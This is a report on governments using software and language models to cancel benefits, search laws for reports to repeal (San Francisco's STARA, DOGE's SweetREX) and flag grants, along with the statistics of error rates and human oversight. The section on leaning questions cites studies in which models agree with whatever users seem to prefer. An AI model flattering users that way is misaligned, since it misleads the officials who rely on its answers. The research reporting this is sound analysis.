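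The software kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, according to Information Age's *Not lawful*. It cancelled 964 people's payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024 (AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025, identifies another 45 cancellations under a separate section of the law.

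The ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found the 964 cancellations unlawful. Besides the fault in the code, the officers had not exercised any discretion. Some recipients might have lost their payments anyway, but it is hard to say how many because nobody considered their circumstances at the time.

The employment department had draft legal advice about the problem in March 2024 but did not pause the decisions until July. In the ombudsman's view, the department had apparently chosen "to pass the risk of the consequences" to job seekers (InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*). Deloitte consultants also found the computer system "increasingly unstable" (IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*).

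In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promises to stop automating decisions that the law requires a person to make, and to compensate the people most likely to have suffered. The ombudsman criticized the department's handling of the people affected in a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025).

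Errors can also arise when programmers first translate law into code. Programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software in the mid-2000s, and the system denied Medicaid to pregnant women who qualified.

### Checking work for Medicaid

American states are now preparing for a much larger matching exercise. Under a 2025 federal law, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or do community service, usually for 80 hours a month, to keep their insurance. Those who don't will have to show that they are exempt, for example because of serious illness. The National Health Law Program notes that federal regulators issued the detailed rules on 1 June 2026. In Arkansas the requirement starts in January 2027, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Team's Use of Arcane Budget Rule Threatens Medicaid Coverage*.

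Nebraska started its Medicaid work rules early. Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, reports that a hospital told Eli McCreary of Omaha he had lost his coverage shortly after doctors diagnosed him with kidney cancer. Clinics and advocacy groups there say the rollout has been full of problems. This case alone does not show whether software, a form or a person was at fault, though a recent diagnosis can take time to reach a state's records.

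States are supposed to check the data they already have before asking people for proof, which should spare many workers the paperwork and can help them keep their benefits. But the wage records that states collect from employers are generally quarterly, as they were in Michigan, while the work requirement is monthly. At the same hourly wage, someone who worked full time in January and not at all in February or March has the same quarterly total as someone who worked a third of those hours in each month. A state that divides the total by three will get the first person's monthly work wrong.

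## Tools that flag laws, rules and reports for repeal

Governments have also used language models to look for laws and regulations to repeal. People usually find out that a benefit has stopped when the money doesn't arrive. But nobody gets a notice when a city stops publishing a report or an agency drops a safety rule, so the people who relied on it may not find out for years.

In 2025, San Francisco and DOGE both used language models to review bodies of law that no official had time to read in full. San Francisco was looking for reports that its departments no longer needed to write, while DOGE wanted to delete half of all federal regulations.

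### Why old duties stay in force

Supporters of these tools argue that legislatures keep adding duties and rarely remove them. The Federal Reserve has reported to Congress every year since 2007 on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, and continued to do so even after the government suspended production of the coins for circulation (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025, *What Is the Law?*). Another report, on the Social Security Administration's printing operations, took 95 employees more than four months, according to a Supreme Court justice (cited in Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*).

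San Francisco's code required about 177 reports in 2000 and 528 by 2025, while the city's workforce grew by only about 10 percent. The growth in reports may be slightly overstated, because the count leaves out any requirements the city had already repealed. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, said many of the reports "end up being read by no one", and that staff who skip a pointless one are technically violating the code.

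The argument is convincing, but after someone finds an old duty, Congress still has to repeal it. The Federal Reserve has recommended ending its coin report since 2012, and Congress has not acted.

### Finding 528 reports in 16 million words

San Francisco's laws and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words. City Attorney David Chiu worked with Stanford University's RegLab, a research group that had built a search tool called STARA (Statutory Research Assistant).

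Legal codes are hard to search because a provision often makes no sense by itself. For example, one list item in federal law includes the words "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved". A reader can tell that this item describes part of a report to Congress only from the list's opening words, which require the President to send Congress a plan.

STARA splits a legal code into its numbered parts and regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words. To each passage it adds the headings above it, the definitions of any special terms, and the beginning or end of any sentence that other provisions interrupt. The user describes what to look for, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter then usually cuts the code down to several thousand candidates. A language model (Meta's Llama 3.3 in the published tests) classifies each candidate as relevant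 or not and gives its reasoning, which a lawyer can check against the provision.

Surani and colleagues tested the tool on three searches. Precision is the share of flagged items that meet the criterion, and recall is the share of qualifying items that the tool flagged.

| Search | Precision | Recall | Found beyond earlier lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that federal law requires for Congress | 96% | 99.5% | 5,365 |
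| Federal crimes | 98% | 99.8% | 514 |
| San Francisco commissions | 94% | 100% | 33 |

These results are very good but less exact than they look. The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 results from each search, and 48 correct out of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 86 to 99 percent. They measured recall against lists people had compiled earlier, so a provision that both the people and the tool missed would not count as an error. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) adds that the results come from searches of one legal code at a time and may not carry over to surveys of all 50 states.

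RegLab has not published precision or recall for the search that produced San Francisco's 528 reports. If precision was 96 percent, as in the federal search for reports, about 20 of the 528 were not reporting requirements. That would have done little harm, since a lawyer drafting a repeal would probably notice there was nothing to repeal. A requirement the tool missed would have stayed in force.

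Most of STARA's advantage came from the added context. When the same system was given the raw text of federal law with basic instructions, it still found 99 percent of the known crimes, but only 58 percent of what it flagged was correct. Commercial research tools did much worse. The early 2025 version of OpenAI's Deep Research found 4 percent of the known crimes, and a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw listed 121 provisions that do not exist.

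Chiu said the city would probably never have undertaken the project without the tool, but RegLab's trial suggests a manual search was feasible. Two city employees looking for commissions found between 11 and 17 an hour, and at that pace 528 reports would take 31 to 48 hours, or about one working week. Thoroughness is a better argument for the software, because one employee found only 60 percent of the known commissions and the other found 86 percent.

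### What the supervisors voted on

STARA found the reporting requirements, and people decided which ones to drop. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) describes the process. City Attorney Chiu's office excluded 40 requirements from the review, such as those in the city charter or in voter-approved measures. It then asked departments which of the remaining 488 they no longer carried out, could merge with another report, or considered useless. Chiu proposed deleting 140, changing 34 and leaving 314 unchanged.

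Some deletions were easy. The public works director had to report every two years on sidewalk zones for newspaper racks, even though the city had removed all the racks. Other proposals involved a real choice, such as auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The departments knew which reports took the most work, but they had an interest in writing fewer. Shamann Walton, a supervisor who opposed the ordinance, complained that "everyone but the public" had been able to weigh in.

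The 362-page ordinance reached a committee hearing in June 2026, a year after Chiu announced it. Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, said it was impossible to review and accurately summarize in the two days she had, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Mission Local (2026) reports that the official summary left out some of the changes, and that Calvillo and a colleague could not always tell what the text would change. Myrna Melgar, another supervisor, ran the ordinance through Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. She agreed with most of it but thought a few changes deserved scrutiny, including one to the tracking of whether women are paid the same as men.

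Mandelman postponed the vote by two weeks. In that time the sponsors restored several reports, including domestic violence data from the police and the district attorney, and reports on sexual harassment. Mission Local (2026) reported that the board passed the ordinance 7–4 on 14 July with the surveillance change still in it. The board gave final approval a week later. The San Francisco Public Press puts the number of reports eliminated at "some 140".

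The delay was useful because supervisors restored reports that had been marked for removal after a year of consultation with departments. Software had made it easy to assemble a very long bill, but the bill still took just as long to read. Calvillo responded that she would send overly complex legislation back to the city attorney to be split into "bite-sized ordinances".

### DOGE's list of 100,000 rules

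According to a DOGE presentation that the Washington Post obtained in July 2025, there are more than 200,000 federal regulations, and 100,000 of them "can be deleted". Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that each agency would use DOGE's software to finish its own list of regulations to delete in under four weeks, by 1 September. DOGE wanted the regulations gone by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, in January 2026.

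The best-documented trial was at HUD, the federal housing department. Christopher Sweet, then a third-year student at the University of Chicago, worked on it with Scott Langmack, who came from a property technology startup. They named the tool SweetREX, and a slide described it as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". Sweet told colleagues that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*. In its presentation, DOGE also claimed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used the software for all its deregulation writing. The sample rows in HUD's instructions concern sugar marketing, so someone had apparently run the tool on agricultural rules too.

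HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of records that Democracy Forward obtained, shows how the tool worked. For each section of a regulation, the tool fetched the statutes the regulation cites as its authority and sent them to the model with the section and a prompt of more than 8,000 words. The model filled in a spreadsheet column headed "Statutorily Required" with "yes" or "no" and an explanation. It also picked out clauses to delete from sections it recommended keeping.

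A "no" in that column is weak grounds for repeal, because Congress often sets a goal and leaves the details to the agency. For example, a law might tell HUD to keep subsidized homes safe without mentioning stair rails. A HUD rule about stair rails would then be lawful even though no statute required the rule.

The prompt also listed nine criteria, some legal and some political. One was whether a regulation lacked "a clear basis in the best reading" of its statute. Others were whether its costs appeared to outweigh the public benefits, or whether it put "undue burdens" on small businesses, and the text of a statute cannot settle either question. The criteria drew partly on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it was "just infeasible" for a language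 model to reach reasoned judgments on that basis. A better model might well read the statutes correctly, but nobody could score its answers the way RegLab scored STARA's, because lawyers disagree about many of these questions.

### Three sentences to keep a rule

DOGE told HUD staff that deletion was "the default case". To accept a proposed deletion, an employee selected "agree" and did little else. Keeping a rule that the tool had marked for deletion required an explanation of three or four sentences, while deleting one that it had marked to keep required about one sentence. Under the instructions, staff would have a follow-up discussion with DOGE, sometimes with attorneys "when they are available".

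DOGE repeatedly assured staff in its slides that they controlled every decision, and attorneys were supposed to edit the resulting documents. Deleting by default is also defensible if the aim is to make officials justify old rules. But it makes the model's mistakes more serious, because a wrong "no" becomes a proposed repeal unless someone has time to write an objection.

TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day. According to The Daily Beast, one employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had marked a rule as outside the statute because "the AI read the language wrong". Nobody has published an error rate. The tool's design probably also caused some errors, since the model would miss a law that made a rule necessary if the regulation did not cite it.

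| | San Francisco | DOGE at HUD |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Does this provision require a report? | Does a statute require this rule, and is the rule worth its costs? |
| Published accuracy | Yes, for similar searches | None |
| If reviewers do nothing | The report stays | The tool proposes repeal |
| Time for review | About a year | Under two weeks for 1,083 sections |
| Before anything ends | Public vote | Public rulemaking, in most cases |

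The question put to the tool mattered most. DOGE could have asked for a list as easy to check as San Francisco's, such as every rule that belongs to a program Congress has closed. HUD's instructions mentioned "defunct programs", but only as something staff might add if the tool had missed it. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA can now search federal regulations as well.

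### From the list to a repeal

After listing a regulation for repeal, an agency normally still has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and issue a final rule, which a court can then review. For changes that nobody is likely to oppose, it can use a shortcut called a direct final rule.

DOGE wanted to automate most of this too. SweetREX would draft the proposal and group the public's comments by argument. Staff would then select "which arguments you believe should be in the Final Rule", and SweetREX would draft that rule. Officials would edit each draft. If they edited lightly, a repeal could go through every legal step without anyone at the agency having read most of the objections. Officials do face pressure to work fast. ProPublica reported that at the Transportation Department, which uses Gemini to draft new rules, one official told colleagues, "We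 want good enough".

Guidance documents, which explain how agencies apply the law, generally need no public comment. The Department of Veterans Affairs has used AI to repeal some guidance that did not fit the administration's priorities, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*.

It is unclear whether HUD has repealed any regulations because of SweetREX. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the records says that they cannot tell and that the Federal Register does not provide the answer. HUD withheld more than 100 related documents.

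The government does not seem to have come near DOGE's target of 100,000 sections. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* that the government's July 2026 plan lists 702 rules to roll back, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion. The two figures may count different things, because one rulemaking can delete many sections, but the 702 would have to remove an average of more than 140 sections each to reach the target. The work continues, though. According to WIRED, Langmack now describes himself as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office.

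## How often the flags are wrong, and why

Nobody has published an error rate for the tools that DOGE used at the veterans' department, the humanities endowment or HUD. Even when a tool has a low error rate, a large share of its flags can be wrong if the cases the agency is looking for are rare.

### Ninety percent accurate and mostly wrong

Suppose an agency has 1,000 grants, and 50 of them meet the criterion for termination. Its tool gives the right answer for 90 percent of the grants that meet the criterion and for 90 percent of those that don't. It correctly flags 45 of the 50, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged grants meet the criterion, so precision is 32 percent, although recall is 90 percent. An official who had heard only that the tool was 90 percent accurate might expect about 14 of the 140 flags to be wrong, when 95 are.

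The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all items that meet the criterion. The same tool gives very different lists as the base rate changes:

| Grants meeting the criterion, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of non-qualifying items that the tool flags. When b is small, precision depends much more on f than on r. To reach 90 percent precision with 50 qualifying grants, this tool could wrongly flag only 5 of the other 950, or about half of one percent.

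When an agency searches the same set of grants twice, the base rate of true cases is lower the second time because the first search has already removed some. At the humanities endowment, ChatGPT received only the grants that staff had already rated as unconnected to DEI and the other topics, so few true cases were left to find unless the staff had missed many.

### When a flag justifies ending something

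Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the gain from a correct termination and C the harm from a wrong one. Ending a flagged item is worth doing only if the expected gain, pB, is greater than the expected harm, (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

If a wrong termination does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agency should be at least 90 percent sure that a termination is correct before making it. On the list of 140 grants, only 45 terminations, or about 32 percent, would be correct. Ending all 140 would bring 45 units of gain and 95 × 9 = 855 units of harm. Even if the harm and the gain were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent and the list would still fall short.

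Nobody has measured the ratio for real grants, and nine is only an illustration. Nine is probably too high for a contract to run a training class and too low for a payment that someone needs for rent. An official who thinks the whole program is waste will put C near zero, and then almost any flag is good enough to act on. Arithmetic can't settle whether the program is waste, but it shows what the official has to believe to justify acting on a flag.

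The same formula can show how much harm a wrong suspension can do, relative to the good a correct one does, before suspending payments stops being worthwhile. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, 61 percent of the families whose payments stopped were ineligible, so the limit was about 1.6 times as much harm as good. In the 2025 rollout, 38 percent were ineligible, and the limit fell to about 0.6 times. HMRC now gives people time to reply before it stops any money, which reduces the harm of a wrong suspension.

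A list with 32 percent precision can still be useful for deciding what to read. Someone who carefully reads the 140 flagged grants will find 45 of the 50 that qualify, without opening the other 860. The threshold also applies to each item separately, and some flags on a list with low precision may be nearly certain to be right, but a bare "yes" from a language model doesn't show which ones.

Flags are wrong for four main reasons, each of which needs a different fix: the tool lacks the relevant text, nobody has defined the criterion, the question is leading, or the model makes a mistake.

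### Text the tool never received

The veterans' department tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. *DOGE's AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts* (Schuessler, 2026) reports that, for the humanities grants, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short summaries taken from the internet.

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) measures the effect of a cut like this. The experiment tested classifiers that can read only 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, on 1,120 documents two to four times that long. The researchers placed the deciding evidence at seven different positions. When the classifiers received only the beginning, one version answered 28 percent of the questions correctly and another 33 percent. Nearly every other way of choosing the text did better, and scanning the whole document in pieces did best. The test puts beginnings at a disadvantage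 because real documents often put important facts first, though the veterans' contracts mostly did not.

A longer input helps larger models as well. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), a small Llama model's score rose from 16 to 24 when it could read 128,000 tokens instead of 16,000. That is still a poor score, so a model may have the right page and make little use of it.

*Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) describes a classifier that the legal technology company Jus Mundi developed on the hypothesis that small, random pieces of a legal document are enough to classify it. This is plausible for sorting documents by type, because almost every page of a court judgment is recognizable as part of one. But whether a maintenance contract protects patients may depend on a single clause, which random excerpts could miss.

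Cut-off text is now the easiest of the four problems to fix. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, notes that most modern models can read very long documents in full. Somebody still has to fetch the full grant application and give it to the model.

### A criterion that nobody defined

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested how much a definition can matter. They had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of protest, terrorism, hate speech and three other concepts, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules.

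Switching the definition of protest changed 40 to 47 percent of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording changed 6 to 12 percent. One model, Qwen 3.6, labeled 5.5 percent of 3,249 texts as protests under the strictest definition and 66.1 percent under the broadest. In one text, about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to demand that a school board member resign. All three models labeled this a protest under a definition that required three participants, but not under one that required 50.

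The models were following the prompt. The researchers deliberately included borderline cases, so a random sample would probably show smaller differences. For hate speech, where hardly any texts qualified under any definition, switching definitions changed only 3 to 5 percent of the labels.

Mamaev and colleagues also let the models answer "indeterminate" when a text lacked a fact that the definition required. The models gave that answer for 9 to 63 percent of the protest texts. Fox's prompt for the humanities grants allowed only "Yes." or "No.", so ChatGPT had to choose one even when a text lacked a necessary fact.

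The people involved did not share a definition of DEI either. McDonald, the endowment's acting chair, testified that, unlike Fox, he did not think the Holocaust was DEI, The Forward reported. ChatGPT's flags therefore have no single precision figure, because every flag was wrong by the staff's ratings and apparently right by Fox's.

Careful readers following written rules also disagree. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models and a simpler rule-based program sort 121,070 descriptions of private grants to American universities by whether they named research as the purpose. Three people independently read a sample of 651, using the same written rules and without seeing the machines' answers. All three agreed on whether the grant was for research in only 77 percent of the descriptions. Some weeks later, one of them reread 150 descriptions and chose the same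 category as before (research, not research or unclear) 75 percent of the time.

How accurate the automated readers appeared depended heavily on which human answers they were compared with. When all four automated readers had answered "research", the first human reader agreed 37 percent of the time. After the three human readers discussed their disagreements, their final answers matched the automated ones 93 percent of the time. A few small grants with very large statistical weights exaggerate that increase. Measured in dollars, agreement rose from 80 to 95 percent. But "research" is a fairly plain word, and these readers had a codebook. Three officials judging whether grants are "equity-related" without one would probably agree less often.

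### Questions that lean

Language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, though the effect depends on the wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

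Ending the question with "right?" often made newer models less likely to agree. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the question ended with "right?" and 14 points more often when it ended with "maybe?". Newer models seem to resist one obvious way of fishing for agreement while still being swayed by users' preferences in general. The effect is presumably smaller when a question does have a correct answer.

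There is also evidence against blaming the yes-or-no format. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models the same legal classification tasks in several forms. In English, all five models chose the "no" option more often when a choice between two named options was changed into a yes-or-no question. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 37 to 63 percent. The models also usually leaned toward "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so this was more a habit of answering "no" than a judgment about the text.

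The breadth of the phrase "relate at all" is a better explanation for why ChatGPT flagged around two-thirds of the humanities descriptions than having to answer yes or no, which probably wasn't the reason.

Officials can also bias a tool by correcting only one kind of mistake, as Lavingia did with missed cuts. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 grants, a more aggressive prompt raises recall from 90 to 96 percent but doubles the rate of wrong flags to 20 percent. The tool finds 3 more qualifying grants but wrongly flags another 95. Precision falls from 32 to 20 percent, but an official who checks only for missed cuts will see an improvement.

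Anyone free to keep rewording a prompt can get close to a result chosen in advance. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models, producing 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could get a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. The study examined statistical conclusions, not individual flags, but an official who rewrites a prompt until the list of flagged items is long enough is making the same kind of selection.

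### Mistakes by the model

Models also make mistakes when the question is clear and the text is complete. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that meant the same thing and used each to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent, depending on the prompt. A majority vote across ten prompts removed most of that variation and improved accuracy. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so current models may well vary less.

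The same prompt can give a different answer when it is run again. Mamaev and colleagues repeated 182 labels with Claude Sonnet 5, and about 8 percent changed. At that rate, rerunning a list of 1,000 grants would change about 80 answers. Some of the changes came from sending texts in batches of up to 50. In one batch of short claims about the news, all 50 labels flipped on the second run, which suggests that the model was labeling the batch as a whole rather than each claim.

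Consistency is easy to test, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to classify answers to a German survey. The model gave almost identical results on two runs, with a reliability score of 0.99, but classified the answers poorly.

Agreement between different models is better evidence, but models make some of the same mistakes. In Koomullil's sample, the three language models, each from a different company, all differed from the settled human answer on 25 of the 651 descriptions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened about once.

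Models can also miss most of what they are supposed to find. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared several models with human readers of Bengali social media posts. On average, the models missed 37 of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 26 of the 35 they had marked as sarcastic. Someone who saw only a short, plausible list of flagged posts could not have known about these misses. The samples are small, however, and models handle Bengali less well than English.

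### Would a better model solve it?

Defenders of automated review can fairly say that DOGE used old, cheap models. Nobody seems to have published results from running the humanities or veterans' department prompts on newer ones. The humanities test would be easy to rerun, because ACLS has posted spreadsheets with the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. A current model would probably make fewer odd connections and follow the length limit.

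Fewer reading errors would make the flags much more precise. If the tool in the example were right 99 percent of the time instead of 90, it would correctly flag about 50 grants and wrongly flag about 10, raising precision from 32 percent to 84 percent. That is still below the 90 percent threshold that applies when a wrong termination does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

A model that reads grants more accurately will still flag many wrong ones if the question it is given is too broad. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 grants pay for the kind of program an executive order targets, while 650 have some connection to the topic. A model that answered "does this relate at all?" perfectly would flag all 650, but the order would target only 8 percent of them. A weaker model might even do better, because it would miss some of the faint connections.

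A more ambitious system could read the order, retrieve the full application, suggest a definition and send unclear cases back to an official, which would be far better than what DOGE built. But several of the definitions that Mamaev and colleagues tested are defensible, and they produce very different lists. Choosing among them is a policy decision because it determines which grants end. A model can set out the options, but if officials never choose one and the model does, they have let it set policy.

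### Testing a tool before relying on it

*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that performance varied with the prompt, the task and the model, and concluded that each use needs its own test. A good result on one task therefore does not show that a tool will work well on another.

The agency should write the definition first, with examples of borderline cases, and then draw random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged items. Two people who know the subject should label the samples independently. They shouldn't see the tool's answers, because people drift toward a model's suggestions, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found with crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. If the two labelers often disagree, the definition needs more work before anyone can sensibly test the tool against it.

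The coders should then discuss the cases they disagreed on. A majority vote among more coders is not equivalent. In Koomullil's study, only one of the three readers originally chose "research" for 84 of the disputed descriptions, but after discussion the three settled on that label for 46 of them.

Past terminations are a poor standard for judging whether a tool's flags are correct. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) cites a lawsuit alleging that NIH built its grant-scanning tool from words that appeared often in the grants it terminated in 2025. If so, testing the tool on those grants would show only that it can find the words it was built from.

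Checking unflagged items takes more work because misses are rare. In the original example, the tool passed 860 grants, 5 of which qualified. A check of 200 would find only about one of them on average. If it found none, the agency could be about 95 percent confident that the tool had missed no more than 13, which would put recall at 78 percent or better. This estimate is rough, but the agency can't estimate recall at all without checking some unflagged items.

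The agency should publish precision and recall with their margins of error, how often the coders agreed, and the share of labels that change when it repeats or rewords the prompt. It should count dollars as well as items. In Koomullil's data, the whole description was "Education" for 45,082 grant entries worth $13.9 billion, so one wrong label on that description would outweigh thousands of others.

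Small samples of human labels can be valuable. Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from 100 human labels gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But the human labels missed many real effects.

Testing sometimes shows that a tool should not be used. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) advises against relying on model labels for high-stakes decisions about individuals, or for concepts whose meaning experts dispute. DEI, as the officials at the humanities endowment used the term, is one of those disputed concepts.

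The review took three weeks, which was enough time to test the humanities prompt. At five minutes per description, two people could each have labeled the same 300 descriptions in 25 hours.

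## Whether a human decided, and who is responsible

Officials who use these tools nearly always say that a person made the final decision. Lavingia said so about the veterans' contracts, Fox about the humanities grants, HMRC about its child benefit suspensions, and DOGE about the rules it wanted HUD to repeal. This is usually true in the narrow sense that somebody approved a list, although Michigan's computer-generated fraud findings and Australia's unlawful cancellations are clear exceptions. But a person can approve a list without being able to judge it or having the authority to approve it.

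### What the law asks of a reviewer

Many governments accept automated tools only if a human stays involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful".

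An agency can satisfy the letter of a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Britain's data protection regulator says such rubber-stamping does not count, so some documents added the word "meaningful". None defines it precisely, but between them they expect a reviewer who can overrule the tool, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that people often overrule tools badly and that the other two conditions are very hard to meet.

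### Deferring to the tool, and overruling it badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by ending a grant that a tool wrongly flagged. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes aviation experiments from 1999 in which Skitka and colleagues found that people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and did less cross-checking when automation was present. It also cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

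London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate, although nobody had told them to follow the system. Training reduces this kind of deference but does not remove it, according to the research Green reviews. A system's explanations can increase people's trust in its wrong answers. But at the humanities endowment they had the opposite effect on McDonald, the acting chairman, who could tell from some of ChatGPT's rationales that a project had nothing to do with DEI.

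A reviewer who often disagrees with a tool is not necessarily correcting its mistakes. In several American jurisdictions, judges regularly overrule risk scores that favor releasing a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Much of this research concerns quick judgments or simulated decisions, so it may exaggerate how badly an official with a week and a complete file would do. Michigan's unemployment cases resemble the terminations more closely. Fraud findings there held up better when staff were involved than when the computer made them alone, perhaps because staff caught some mistakes, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Reviewers still reversed 44 percent of the findings that involved staff.

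### When a reviewer makes a bad tool acceptable

Green also argues that requiring human oversight can lead governments to adopt tools they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court acknowledged the score's flaws but relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is worth using only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to do that.

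The earlier example of 140 flagged grants shows how this could happen with terminations. Only 45 of the flags were right. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the 95 wrong flags and never rejects a correct one. The agency then ends 45 grants correctly and about 47 wrongly. The reviewer has halved the mistakes, but if the agency would not have used the tool without a reviewer, all 47 wrongful terminations result from the review policy, which was meant to prevent them.

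Green would keep human reviewers but make agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. The main difficulty is that officials already make many decisions badly without any tool, and a demanding test for new tools would not improve those decisions. Green also leaves open how much better oversight could become, and a large experiment has since produced more encouraging results.

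### A review that worked

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomized trial with child protection workers in an American county. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five workers, including at least one supervisor, decides whether to send an investigator, and does so for about 30 percent of reports. The trial covered 4,681 cases. In a randomly chosen group of them, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would end up in foster care within two years.

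The workers did not have to consult or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group where workers had the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so they must have made better choices about which ones to investigate.

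Workers with the tool did not simply follow the score, since they did not investigate more of the children who scored high. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted workers to consider information it did not contain, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because legal and practical constraints prevented the study from including a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

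Grimon and Mills think it probably mattered that the workers had information the algorithm lacked, knew what went into the score, and discussed each case as a group. Unlike the HUD tool's output, the score also did not include a proposed decision that somebody then had to argue against.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, but only when the chatbots were accurate.

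### Who decided at the humanities endowment

According to court papers about the humanities grants, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants" on 12 March 2025, the day they first met. It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent, which Cavanaugh thought "can presumably be clawed back". Fox did not yet have the staff ratings he would use to choose grants for ChatGPT.

McDonald did not oppose the project as a whole. He testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", but he tried to save some grants. Nobody told him that a chatbot had written the rationales, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate way to choose which grants to terminate.

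On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would "prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them, and called the message a "time pressure tactic". McDonald replied to Fox on 1 April that DOGE should let a project continue if its own rationale showed no connection to DEI. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision".

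Cavanaugh and Fox rejected the request and, shortly before the notices went out, added more grants that staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. One grant that DOGE added was for Holocaust education at Seton Hall University. McDonald testified that he considered it neither DEI nor wasteful.

DOGE staff also wrote the notices that Fox sent, and McDonald's only part was to let them use his name. The notices told recipients to email him with urgent questions. Christopher Thornton, who ran the endowment's research programs, wrote to one recipient that "this was not an agency decision".

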